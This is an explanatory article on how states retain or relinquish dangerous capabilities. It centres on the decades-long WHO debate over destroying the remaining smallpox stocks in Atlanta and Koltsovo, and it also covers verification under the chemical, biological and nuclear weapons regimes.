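# Whether states give up powerful technologies: the smallpox stocks and other retained dangerous capabilities

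## What does it mean for a state to give up a dangerous capability?

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two governments still hold live variola virus, which causes the disease. The United States keeps its stock at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and Russia keeps its stock at VECTOR, a state virology centre near Novosibirsk. In 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying the remaining stocks, yet WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* records visits to VECTOR in November 2025 and to Atlanta in the spring of 2026.

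Smallpox is the best-known of several cases in public health and arms control in which governments have promised to give up a dangerous capability. Since the 1970s, governments have also promised to destroy biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, and a few have dismantled nuclear weapons. Some did what they promised, while others delayed, kept the part that the rules allowed, or lied.

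### Stocks, equipment and know-how

A weapons capability has three parts: the physical stock (vials, shells, warheads, mines), the equipment that produces it, and the know-how of the people who run the equipment. Stocks are much easier to destroy than know-how. A state with a hundred shells of nerve agent can eliminate the stock by burning the agent and crushing the casings. But the plant that made the agent can make more, so the state has to dismantle the plant as well. The chemists who worked there will still remember which step of the synthesis tends to go wrong, and there is no procedure for erasing that knowledge. Given money and a willing government, they could rebuild the plant much faster than they first built it.

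The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. As outlined in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by the treaty's inspectorate, Article IV covers destroying the weapons and Article V covers destroying or converting the plants that made them, but no article covers what chemists know.

After a state destroys its weapons, it still has a latent capability, meaning the know-how, material and equipment that would let it rebuild. The best measure of this capability is probably how long rebuilding would take. A state might need weeks if its plant is still standing, or years if the plant has been demolished and its chemists have retired. Any country with a modern chemical industry has some latent capability, even if it never made a weapon, so hardly any industrial state could give up a weapon if that meant having no latent capability at all.

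Relinquishment therefore means, more loosely, giving up a capability already held or within reach, with the intention of not rebuilding it. The definition covers a government that stops a nuclear programme a year short of a bomb, but not one that could never have started a programme. The intention matters because armies routinely scrap old munitions to make room for better ones, and nobody would call that disarmament. Outside observers have to infer the intention from what the state does with its facilities and staff.

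The computer scientist Bill Joy used the word more broadly in 2000, when he argued for "relinquishment" of technologies that nobody had yet built, meaning limits on developing them. Matthijs Maas, who quotes Joy in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), prefers "restraint", a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Maas also warns that people tend to underestimate how often states hold back, because new weapons and failed treaties stay in public memory, while a project that a government dropped at the design stage is barely remembered or leaves no record. Any tally of weapons kept and given up will miss some of these projects.

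Retention means keeping a stock or capability after a commitment or recommendation to destroy it. The definition deliberately covers both a government that breaks a treaty and one that declines to follow advice, although the law treats these very differently.

### Four ways a capability outlives a promise

A government can postpone the deadline for giving up a capability without withdrawing its promise to do so. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states that governs WHO, has done this with smallpox more than once. In 2011 it postponed the decision for three years while reaffirming that the stocks should be destroyed once "crucial research" was complete, as CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* reported. Nobody deceives anyone in a case like this, but people seldom all agree that research is complete, and those holding the virus are best placed to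 propose another experiment.

A state can keep a stock under an exemption, a clause that lets it hold some of a banned item, usually for research, defence or training. Negotiators write the exemption into the agreement at the start. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, for example, lets its members keep some mines to train the people who clear them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as Chemistry World notes, makes an exception for small quantities for research. The treaty's Verification Annex limits a state to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for all permitted purposes together. The negotiators presumably accepted this limit because a tonne of nerve agent is ample for laboratory work but very little for an army.

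A government can also hide what it promised to destroy, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty banning such weapons. It can also forget what it still has. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found vials of live smallpox virus that probably dated from the 1950s.

Hiding a stock is morally very different from forgetting one, but an inspector cannot easily tell the two apart. Neither stock is declared, so nobody goes to look at it. A stock whose destruction has been postponed, or that has been exempted, is on a list and in a known building, and other governments can argue about it. The smallpox virus in Atlanta and Novosibirsk is declared, so people who want it destroyed know where it is, and it is among the most closely watched dangerous material in the world.

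### Correct and complete

Verification is checking that a state has done what it promised. It involves two separate questions, and public discussion often runs them together.

Suppose a state declares 100 chemical shells, and inspectors count all 100 and watch them burn in a furnace. The inspectors have verified that the declaration was correct, meaning that the shells on it existed and have been destroyed. But counting the declared shells, however carefully, can't show whether the declaration was complete, because the state may have had another 20 that it didn't declare.

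To learn about the other 20, inspectors need evidence from outside the declaration. They might compare the plant's purchases of raw material with its declared output. If the plant bought enough for 120 shells, the difference may be hidden shells, or it may have an innocent explanation such as spoiled batches, test firings or bad bookkeeping. Matching figures are reassuring but not conclusive, since a state prepared to hide shells may also be prepared to alter its books. Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by counting, but they can only become more confident that it is complete, by searching in sensible places and finding nothing.

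The vocabulary comes from nuclear inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Laura Rockwood, who had spent 28 years in the agency's legal office, described the early inspections in a 2014 article, *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. For the first two decades, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites, one facility at a time, and did not try to establish that the country had no undeclared material elsewhere. The discovery in 1991 of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq, a country under IAEA inspection, exposed this flaw. The IAEA has acknowledged that its system in that period had "limited capability" to deal with completeness.

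The agency's member states responded quickly, asking it in September 1991 to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. In 1993 they applied the same standard to North Korea after inspectors found an anomaly in that country's first report. The agency began to assess each state as a whole instead of adding up the results from separate buildings. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider routine access to information and places.

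Some governments have resisted, and one of their serious arguments is that nobody can prove a negative. Hans Blix, the agency's director general in the 1990s, acknowledged to the board that no system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Rockwood answers that a search that finds nothing is still evidence. By 2003 the agency had looked for signs that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme, had found none, and could conclude with high confidence, and correctly, that there was no such programme. The example is a good one, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works, because inspectors in Iraq had powers from the UN Security Council that they do not have in most countries.

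Critics also argued that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared activity but may not go looking for them. Rockwood calls this argument disingenuous, and it is hard to disagree, because an inspectorate that waits for signs will mostly learn what the state has chosen to show it. Blix compared the approach to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

### The two weapons conventions

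The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 member states. Members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons (Article I), and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes (Article II). Original members had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy or divert theirs.

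The ban depends on purpose. It applies to agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The treaty created no inspectorate to determine which purpose a stock serves. A state that suspects another can consult it under Article V or ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI. The treaty's three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), are permanent members of the Council and can veto its decisions, which makes Article VI nearly useless for a complaint against any of them.

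The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, contains a similar core commitment but has many more provisions for checking compliance. The text reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts* binds each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. The treaty also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check what states do. A new member must declare its weapons and plants within 30 days and then destroy them. The OPCW also monitors certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients in civilian industry, which gives it some view of latent capability. A member that doubts another's compliance can request a challenge inspection at short notice and at any location, which the OPCW describes as a procedure "with no right of refusal".

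Declarations and supervised destruction mostly help check that what a state declares is correct. Challenge inspection is the treaty's strongest tool for checking that the declaration is complete, but it works only if some government suspects a violation, can name a location, and is willing to make the accusation. When the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the world's declared stockpiles were gone, which did not rule out undeclared weapons. Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of air strikes, and handed over a stockpile. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials* reports that Bashar al-Assad's government nevertheless failed to declare its whole programme and tried to mislead the inspectors. After that government fell, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical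 munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014.

### Recommendations and duties

No treaty requires anyone to destroy the smallpox virus. The calls for destruction came from the World Health Assembly, and their legal force depends on WHO's constitution. Article 19 lets the Assembly adopt conventions by a two-thirds vote, but these bind only the states that accept them. Article 21 lets it adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including quarantine rules and drug standards, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time. Article 23 lets it make recommendations to members on everything else within WHO's field. The resolutions on the smallpox stocks are recommendations, so members must report to WHO each year on what they have done about them but have no legal duty to follow them.

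The World Health Assembly has repeatedly allowed the smallpox stocks to be kept. Its resolution *Smallpox eradication*, adopted in May 2002, authorized their "further, temporary, retention" for research, on the understanding that the research would be time-limited and that there would be periodic reviews. In 2007 the Assembly told WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years. At the Assembly in May 2024, member states noted that research on countermeasures should continue, according to a WHO progress report.

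Keeping smallpox is therefore different from keeping a banned weapon. A government that secretly retains chemical shells breaks its binding commitment under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for sanctions. The United States and Russia have kept variola virus openly, under inspection, and with the consent of the World Health Assembly, which wants it destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention covers the virus, as it does any pathogen, and either government would breach it by holding the stocks for use as a weapon. But the treaty permits holding them for peaceful purposes such as vaccine and drug research.

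Recommendations still have some political force. In 2011 American officials brought the Assembly a resolution asking for at least five more years, rather than simply announcing that they were keeping the virus, and they accepted three. The United States may now be less inclined to ask, because Article 23 recommendations are addressed to WHO members and it completed its withdrawal in January 2026. According to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the government would coordinate with the organization only as far as the withdrawal required. A WHO team still inspected the Atlanta repository three months later. WHO (2026) reported that the team found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan.

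## Why does the smallpox virus still exist?

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. By then WHO had begun asking laboratories whether they held variola virus, and around 75 had said they did. Hospitals and universities had collected samples for decades to diagnose patients and compare strains, and few still had much use for them. WHO urged laboratories to destroy the samples or pass them to a laboratory with better containment, but it could not search their freezers. *Smallpox* (The World Today, 2011) noted that laboratories answered the survey voluntarily, so nobody could rule out stocks they had hidden or did not know about.

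### From Birmingham to two laboratories

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson and his group studied variola virus. She died on 11 September and is the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught it from her and recovered. Bedson killed himself while in quarantine at home, a few days before Parker died.

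A government inquiry under the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that air currents had probably carried the virus up a service duct to a room where Parker made telephone calls. When the safety regulator prosecuted the university in 1979, expert witnesses disputed that route and the court found the university not guilty. Nobody has established how the virus reached her. After the Birmingham case, universities found it hard to justify keeping the virus, and the number of laboratories holding it fell quickly.

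In 1980 the World Health Assembly adopted 19 recommendations for the period after eradication. According to WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016), they included a vaccine reserve, investigation of rumoured cases, and safety checks on laboratories that still held the virus. The policy in 1980 was to confine the virus to a few supervised sites, although people often describe destruction as the plan from the start.

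Four countries declared stocks in 1981: Britain, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. Britain sent its collection to Atlanta in 1982, and South Africa destroyed its live virus in 1983. South Africa kept some cloned fragments of the virus's DNA until January 2014, when it destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

That left one American and one Soviet collection. The World Today says the World Health Assembly chose Koltsovo, the town where VECTOR is located, in 1984. But the Soviet collection was then at the Institute of Virus Preparations in Moscow, and it stayed there into the 1990s. Most accounts date the move to VECTOR to 1994, while others give 1998 as the official transfer. By April 1999, a report to the Assembly had named VECTOR as the Russian repository. VECTOR was an awkward choice because it had worked on smallpox for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

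### The first deadlines

In 1986, WHO's Committee on Orthopoxvirus Infections, a group of specialists in smallpox and related viruses, called for the remaining smallpox stocks to be destroyed but set no date. Over the following decades, experts and governments proposed several dates, moved them, and eventually stopped setting them.

| Year | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | WHO committee recommends destruction, with no date | End of the post-eradication programme |
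| 1990 | Expert committee proposes 31 December 1993 | Time to sequence the virus's DNA first |
| 1994 | Same committee proposes 30 June 1995 | Risk of release outweighs research value |
| 1996 | Assembly names 30 June 1999, subject to another vote | Time to build consensus |
| 1999 | Assembly allows retention until 2002 at the latest | Drug and vaccine research; no consensus |
| 2002 | Assembly extends retention, with no end date | Research unfinished |
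| 2007 | Assembly orders a major review for 2010 | No agreement on a deadline |
| 2011 | Assembly postpones the question to 2014 | No consensus after the review |
| 2014 | Assembly sets no date | Disagreement; new ways to build viruses from DNA |
| 2019 | Assembly sets no date | Committee majority still wants live virus for drug research |
| 2024 | Assembly supports retention, with a review in 2029 or sooner | Research on smallpox and mpox |

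The 1993 deadline grew out of an American offer. In May 1990 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, told the Assembly that the United States would sequence the virus's DNA and then destroy its stock. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. A published sequence would preserve much of the scientific information in the virus after the stocks were gone. In December a new WHO expert group, the Ad Hoc Committee on Orthopoxvirus Infections, recommended destroying both collections by the end of 1993.

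The deadline passed with both collections intact. Scientists had objected on public health and research grounds, and in January 1994 WHO's Executive Board, the smaller body that prepares the Assembly's business, was asked to consider the matter before the stocks were destroyed. The expert committee met again that September. According to The World Today, supporters of retention now pointed to hidden or forgotten samples, and to the bodies of smallpox victims in Siberian permafrost that might thaw. The committee still unanimously confirmed its advice to destroy the stocks, this time on 30 June 1995. The Board put off discussing the committee's report, and that date also passed without the stocks being destroyed.

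In 1996 the Assembly finally took up the question in resolution WHA49.10, which recommended destroying the virus on 30 June 1999, but only after a further decision by the Assembly to go ahead. The United States supported this arrangement. The official purpose of the three-year wait was to build a broader consensus. The requirement for another decision probably mattered more than the date, because the virus would be kept unless the Assembly acted again, whereas under an ordinary deadline someone would have had to intervene to save it.

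In early 1998 WHO asked its 191 member states whether the remaining smallpox virus stocks should be destroyed. Of the 79 that answered, 74 favoured destruction, four were undecided and one was opposed. This majority is less decisive than it looks, because 112 states had not replied and the survey gave the same weight to a country with no virus as to the two that would have to destroy theirs.

By the time the expert committee met in January 1999, its members were divided. Five wanted the virus destroyed by June, two wanted it destroyed eventually, with a review in five years, and two wanted to keep it. The last two argued that destroying it would give up any scientific value it might turn out to have. Other members accepted that research on the virus might be useful but worried more about an escape. All nine agreed that both repositories should keep cloned DNA from three strains and that killed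 virus should remain available for diagnostic tests.

They also proposed that heads of state, rather than senior health officials, sign the certificates of destruction. By 15 April WHO staff had drafted a resolution for the Assembly under which destruction would begin by 30 June and finish by the end of the year.

### The American reversal

A week later, President Bill Clinton's administration announced that the United States would keep its stock. It argued that other countries might hold the virus secretly, and that scientists needed live virus to develop drugs and a safer vaccine. The worry about secret stocks had some basis, because Western governments had learned during the 1990s that the Soviet Union had prepared smallpox as a weapon.

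The scientific part of the argument drew on a report from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government. The report's case for new drugs, as summarized in The World Today, was that the existing vaccine could be dangerous for people with HIV or atopic dermatitis, a common skin condition. The US government, which had offered destruction in 1990, was now its most powerful opponent.

In May 1999 the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA52.10. According to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (1999), the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, noted that its members disagreed about doing so that June, and authorized the two laboratories to keep them until 2002 at the latest. The permitted research covered antiviral drugs, better vaccines, and the genetics of the virus and how it causes disease. WHO was to control the work, but member states or other outside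 bodies would have to pay for it.

The Assembly also asked for a new expert group to work out what research, if any, was needed before members could agree on a date. This group became the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which first met in December 1999. The committee's view was that some further research could be justified, but "under no circumstances" beyond the end of 2002, according to an April 2000 paper for the board that prepares the Assembly's business.

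The committee also had doubts about the programme's animal research. Drug regulators would want evidence from animals infected with variola virus, but scientists had worked on the virus for decades without finding a suitable animal. Most participants accepted the need to look for one, but doubted that the results would correspond directly to human disease. Any research plan that relied on finding a suitable animal within three years was optimistic.

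### Retention without a date

By early 2002 the research was clearly not going to finish on time. The previous autumn, someone had mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and the US government was even less willing to destroy material it thought useful against bioterrorism. In May the Assembly extended its authorization.

The new resolution, WHA55.15, had no end date. The World Health Assembly asked instead for a new date to be proposed when research results "allow consensus to be reached" on the timing. The resolution still described retention as temporary and the research as time-limited, but requiring consensus gave a determined minority something close to a veto. Members who wanted to keep the virus could now decline to agree on a date, instead of having to win a fresh extension every few years.

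In 2006, 46 African countries tried to restore a deadline by proposing that the stocks be destroyed by June 2010, according to CIDRAP News (2006), which drew on a report by the Sunshine Project, a campaign group against biological weapons. Namibia, speaking for them, cited concern about the safety and security of the stocks. The United States and Russia opposed the date, and the United States offered a "major review" in 2010 instead. A working group failed to reach agreement, and the Assembly passed the matter to the Executive Board.

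The compromise a year later, resolution WHA60.1, was much closer to the American position. The Assembly ordered a review of the research in 2010 and postponed the decision on a destruction date to 2011, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years* (2007). South Africa, by then speaking for the 46, had itself proposed that the group accept 2010 as the date for considering a review, according to the South African Government's *Health on smallpox eradication at World Health Assembly* (2006). That source is dated 2006 but appears to describe the 2007 agreement.

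The countries that wanted the virus destroyed did get two concessions. The Assembly banned genetic engineering of the virus and scheduled the inspections every two years, according to *WHA Agrees on “Major Review” of Smallpox Virus Research* (Lim, 2007).

### The 2011 dispute

The review gave supporters of destruction their best argument so far. WHO had commissioned a scientific survey of research since 1999 and asked a separate group of independent experts to judge whether more work with live virus was necessary. According to The World Today, the group thought the only remaining reason to keep the virus was to satisfy drug regulators. The group recommended that researchers and regulators look for a way around that requirement.

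At the Assembly in May 2011, the United States, Russia and four other countries nevertheless proposed keeping the stocks, with a report on progress in five years. Iran led the opposition, speaking for the 22 countries in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. It argued that the Assembly had approved the research only on condition that it was time-limited, and that two deadlines had already passed. It also said that destroying the stocks would end the threat of an accidental or deliberate release.

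The fullest account of the debate is Lim's (2011) *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours destruction. In this account, China and Thailand argued that the vaccines and diagnostic tests were already good enough. Thailand added that the stocks belonged to WHO, not to the United States or Russia. The Russian delegate replied that destruction could not be undone. The United States said undisclosed stocks might exist elsewhere, and Zimbabwe answered that nobody had documented any.

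The two camps described the balance of opinion very differently. The American delegation claimed 27 countries for its position and seven for Iran's, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011). Seven is hard to reconcile with the 22 countries for which Iran was speaking. The 27 was, if anything, too low, because it matches the number of formal co-sponsors, and the European Union also wanted to keep the virus for the time being, though most of its members had not sponsored the text. African countries, which had been united in 2006, were split, and several now sponsored the American text. Lim, citing unnamed sources, attributes this to heavy American lobbying, up to the level of heads of state.

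Iran asked for a secret ballot if the question came to a vote, but it never did. About 50 countries negotiated for more than five hours in closed session without agreeing. Switzerland then suggested waiting until 2014, while Thailand preferred 2013 and Kenya 2012. Margaret Chan, WHO's director general, brokered a deal that put the subject on the agenda for 2014.

WHO's rules would have allowed the Assembly to vote on destruction, as it had voted in 1966 to launch the intensified campaign against smallpox. But a majority for destruction would have produced only another recommendation, which the United States and Russia could have declined to follow. Supporters of destruction may well have preferred a postponement to finding out whether the two countries would comply.

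### From 2014 to 2024

Before the 2014 World Health Assembly, members of the Executive Board raised the newer concern that laboratories might soon be able to build the virus from synthetic DNA. The Assembly again set no date for destroying the remaining stocks. A WHO advisory group on synthetic biology concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased, and in 2016 member states asked the variola committee to reconsider which research still needed live virus.

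In September 2018, most of the committee's members saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines beyond the studies already approved, and members were divided over diagnostic tests. But a majority still wanted live virus for work on antiviral drugs, according to a report to the 2019 World Health Assembly. American regulators had approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in July 2018, and the committee wanted a second drug that worked in a different way. The 2019 Assembly left the stocks in place, and the committee's research programme was renewed for 2020 to 2022.

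In 2022 mpox (formerly monkeypox), which is caused by a related virus, spread to more than 100 countries. Health services used vaccines and a drug developed against smallpox, which greatly strengthened the political case for the research. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the variola committee has advised by consensus keeping the virus, and in May 2024 the Assembly "endorsed the continuing retention" of the virus, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner if needed.

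"Endorsed" may be slightly too strong, since member states only "noted" the case for further research in WHO's *Progress reports* (2025), but there was no sign of a confrontation like the one in 2011.

### How WHO oversees the virus

The variola committee oversees all research with live virus, sequencing of strains, inspections, and distribution of viral DNA to other laboratories. It began with 16 members from every WHO region. They serve as individual experts, not as delegates, although several work for their governments' agencies.

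Scientists who want to use live virus need approval for each project. Under the procedure set in 2000, they send a proposal to a five-member subcommittee before applying for funding. The subcommittee checks that the work fits the committee's priorities and timetable, and is supposed to deal with the proposal within four weeks. The scientists also need permission from Atlanta or VECTOR, the only places where the work is allowed. In 2018 the committee assessed ten continuing projects, and WHO's secretariat approved all of them.

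In *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling of Smallpox*, Lewis (2023) lists projects for 2020 to 2023, including sequencing 40 virus samples in Atlanta and 50 of the 88 samples still unsequenced at VECTOR. Both laboratories were also testing antibodies and possible drugs against live virus.

The holders of the virus have a say in these decisions. The procedure gave each repository one of the five seats on the subcommittee, and under terms of reference updated in 2021, the repositories' members on the main committee became permanent representatives, according to WHO (2022). This is practical because hardly anyone else has recent experience working with variola virus, but it leaves the committee better placed to judge whether an experiment is sound than to decide whether the whole programme should end. The African group had asked in 2006 for a more broadly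 representative committee.

WHO also recommends rules for laboratories everywhere. These prohibit genetic engineering of variola virus and any attempt to produce live virus from DNA, and they allow only the two repositories to hold more than 20% of the viral genome. The rules bind a laboratory only if its government writes them into national law or biosafety guidelines.

WHO sends outside experts to inspect each repository. They usually come after the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, so they can enter rooms that are hard to reach while people handle live virus. For the 2019 visits, WHO used a European laboratory safety standard with 16 elements and planned to send the same team to both sites. After the 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO (2017) asked CDC for a plan within 30 days to address the problems the inspectors had noted. The laboratory remains responsible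 for safety throughout. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details.

The inspections are less regular than the two-year rule implies. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 visits since 2009, but there were three-year gaps at Atlanta even before the COVID-19 pandemic. The longest gap was at VECTOR, which holds one of the world's two declared smallpox collections. Outside inspectors apparently did not examine that collection between February 2019 and October 2023. WHO had rescheduled a visit for December 2021 because of the pandemic, but the list shows no inspection on that date.

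Published inspection findings have been favourable. Inspectors first visited in October 1999 and February 2000 and found conditions at both sites fully satisfactory, according to a report to the World Health Assembly. In 2019 WHO reported that inspectors had repeatedly found both repositories up to international standards, though they had also recommended improvements.

Inspectors last visited VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025. WHO's list gives the visit's title and dates but no findings, so it shows only that inspectors had access. WHO has published more about the visit to Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The team examined documents and the building, talked to staff, and checked what CDC had done since the previous inspection. WHO's summary describes "sustained compliance" with international standards and also mentions areas to strengthen further.

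An inspection of this kind can establish whether a laboratory stores the virus safely. Inspectors do not search for undeclared virus elsewhere in the country, and they have no mandate to decide whether the laboratory should have the virus.

### After the American withdrawal

The Atlanta inspection was the first since the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. Over the previous year, the government had stopped funding WHO and withdrawn all US personnel from it. American officials let the inspectors in even though CDC's announcement does not mention smallpox and the limited contact it allowed does not obviously cover a laboratory inspection.

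The United States had good reasons to allow the inspection. An uninspected American stock would invite suspicion and give Russia an excuse to refuse inspectors at VECTOR. It would also weaken the American case for keeping the virus, which has always relied on the claim that the research is open and internationally supervised. Still, one visit is weak evidence of a settled policy. When WHO wrote its summary, CDC had not yet sent the follow-up plan that the inspectors requested, and on the two-year schedule the next Atlanta inspection is not due until 2028.

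The withdrawal has a clearer effect on the Assembly. If the United States is still outside WHO in 2029, it will have no vote in the review, while Russia will. American diplomats could still lobby other governments, as they did in 2011. But the Assembly would be making a recommendation about a stock held by a non-member, and Thailand's old claim that the virus belongs to WHO would be even harder to enforce.

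### From a date to a review

In 1999 the committee's task was to identify the research that had to be finished before governments could agree to destroy the smallpox stocks, and it expected to need three years. In 2018 most of its members wanted a second antiviral drug, and by November 2021 American regulators had approved one, brincidofovir. The committee noted that the programme was meeting its objectives and recommended that the approved projects continue. Three years later it recommended work on additional drugs, after hearing that the mpox virus could become resistant to tecovirimat in rare patients who needed long treatment.

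Each of these recommendations may have been reasonable when the committee made it, but together they changed the purpose of the research. The programme began as a list of tasks to complete before destroying the virus, and it has become part of the world's standing preparation for smallpox and mpox. Because mpox is still spreading, research on it has no obvious end.

The Assembly also no longer has to renew permission to keep the virus. Under its 1999 resolution, that permission would have run out in 2002 unless members renewed it. If governments fail to agree at the review planned for 2029, as happened in 2011, the virus will stay in Atlanta and Koltsovo.

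## Are the reasons for keeping the smallpox virus good ones?

The scientific case for keeping live variola virus was strongest in 1999, when there was no approved drug for smallpox and the vaccine could seriously harm people with weak immune systems. That year a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the most compelling reason to keep the virus for the long term was to develop antiviral drugs. The committee's task was to assess what science would lose without the virus, not to weigh that loss against the danger of an escape. According to *Smallpox Research Activities* (LeDuc, Damon and colleagues, 2002), the American research programme took its objectives from the committee's report.

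In 2009 a second Institute committee still saw a need for live virus, mainly to get antivirals approved and to assess new kinds of vaccine. A year later, WHO's independent reviewers accepted only the need to satisfy drug regulators. The two groups disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because both thought much of the remaining need for live virus came from regulators' requirements.

### What scientists used the live virus for

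Nobody can test a smallpox drug on patients, because there are none, and infecting volunteers would be unethical. So the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug on evidence from animals, together with safety trials in healthy people. The most obvious way to get that evidence was to infect animals with variola, the smallpox virus, and treat them, but variola naturally infects only humans, and the illness it causes in laboratory animals does not closely match human smallpox.

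Damon, Damaso and McFadden acknowledge this problem in *Are We There Yet?* (2014), although they wrote the article to defend further work with live virus. Inger Damon ran CDC's poxvirus branch at the time, so she worked for one of the two institutions that hold the virus.

The FDA has approved two smallpox drugs mainly on evidence from viruses related to variola. It approved tecovirimat in 2018 because the drug prevented deaths in monkeys infected with the mpox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox, and it approved brincidofovir in 2021 on similar evidence from rabbits and mice. Scientists also checked that both drugs worked against live variola in cell cultures, and in a few experiments on monkeys infected with variola, tecovirimat prevented deaths and reduced the amount of virus the animals shed. These tests were useful because a drug that stops variola's relatives might fail against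 variola itself.

VECTOR's main drug is NIOCH-14, which Russia licensed in October 2022, according to Lewis. It is chemically close to tecovirimat and works the same way, so a virus resistant to one would probably resist the other.

The case for keeping live variola is even weaker for vaccines. Making smallpox vaccine doesn't require variola, because the vaccine contains vaccinia, a related virus that usually causes only a mild infection. The two best-known safer vaccines, MVA-BN and LC16m8, use weakened strains of vaccinia that scientists in West Germany and Japan had developed by the 1970s. Since 1999 researchers have mixed live variola with blood serum from vaccinated people to see whether antibodies in the serum neutralize it, which gives some reassurance that a vaccine would work. VECTOR did this test for OrthopoxVac, a newer vaccine that Russia licensed in November 2022.

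The biggest improvement in preparedness may have been the increase in vaccine supply, for which governments needed money and factories but not variola virus. The United States had 15.4 million doses, all about 20 years old, when LeDuc and Jahrling (2001) wrote *Strengthening national preparedness for smallpox*. By 2019 the world's stockpiles held an estimated 600 to 700 million doses, according to a report to the World Health Assembly.

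Diagnostic tests depended more on the stocks. A doctor who sees a suspicious rash needs a test that can tell smallpox from mpox, and the test's designers need to know variola's DNA sequence. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) reports that scientists had sequenced about 50 samples. Those sequences allowed laboratories to develop sensitive genetic tests. Live virus is still useful for checking rapid tests that detect the virus's proteins, but the variola committee has been trying to end this use. In 2021, according to WHO, it recommended developing tests that could be validated without live virus. In 2024 it asked for any such use of live virus to be kept to a minimum.

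Damon and colleagues attribute the progress up to 2014 largely to work with related viruses, alongside the approved work with variola. They acknowledge that most of WHO's reviewers had by then moved towards ending live-virus research, but argue that the original goals remained unmet because no new antiviral was fully licensed and good tests were not widely approved. Regulators have since licensed three drugs and several newer vaccines, so most of the work is finished by the standard that Damon and colleagues set in 2014.

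This does not show that the 1999 decision was a mistake. Nobody knew then that regulators would accept evidence from related viruses, and three more years of research was a modest request. The case for keeping the virus must now depend on what further research would add.

### From sequencing to mpox

The stated purpose of keeping the virus has changed several times. In 1986 the WHO committee that first recommended destroying it thought scientists could use cloned copies of its genes for future studies, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. By 1990 the plan was to sequence the virus before destroying it, and that December the committee approved joint American and Russian studies, as *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?* recounts.

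Sequencing the smallpox virus was meant to make destroying the stocks acceptable, but it also made destruction less final, because someone might use the sequence to synthesize the virus. American scientists published the complete genome of one strain in 1993, and Russian scientists sequenced another at about the same time, so destroying the stocks in 1996 would have left the published sequence in libraries. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, was therefore wrong to claim, in a comment on a paper for the 2024 World Health Assembly, that destroying the virus in 1996, "as originally mandated", would have prevented any risk of synthesis because nobody had sequenced it by then. The group also got the date wrong, since the first deadline was the end of 1993 and the Assembly's 1996 resolution named 1999.

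Once scientists had sequenced some strains, governments could no longer use sequencing as the main reason for delaying the virus's destruction. From 1999 the purpose of keeping it was to develop drugs, vaccines and tests, and in 2005 the World Health Assembly narrowed this to research essential for public health. Sequencing continued as a secondary project. In November 2021 both laboratories expected to finish it within two years.

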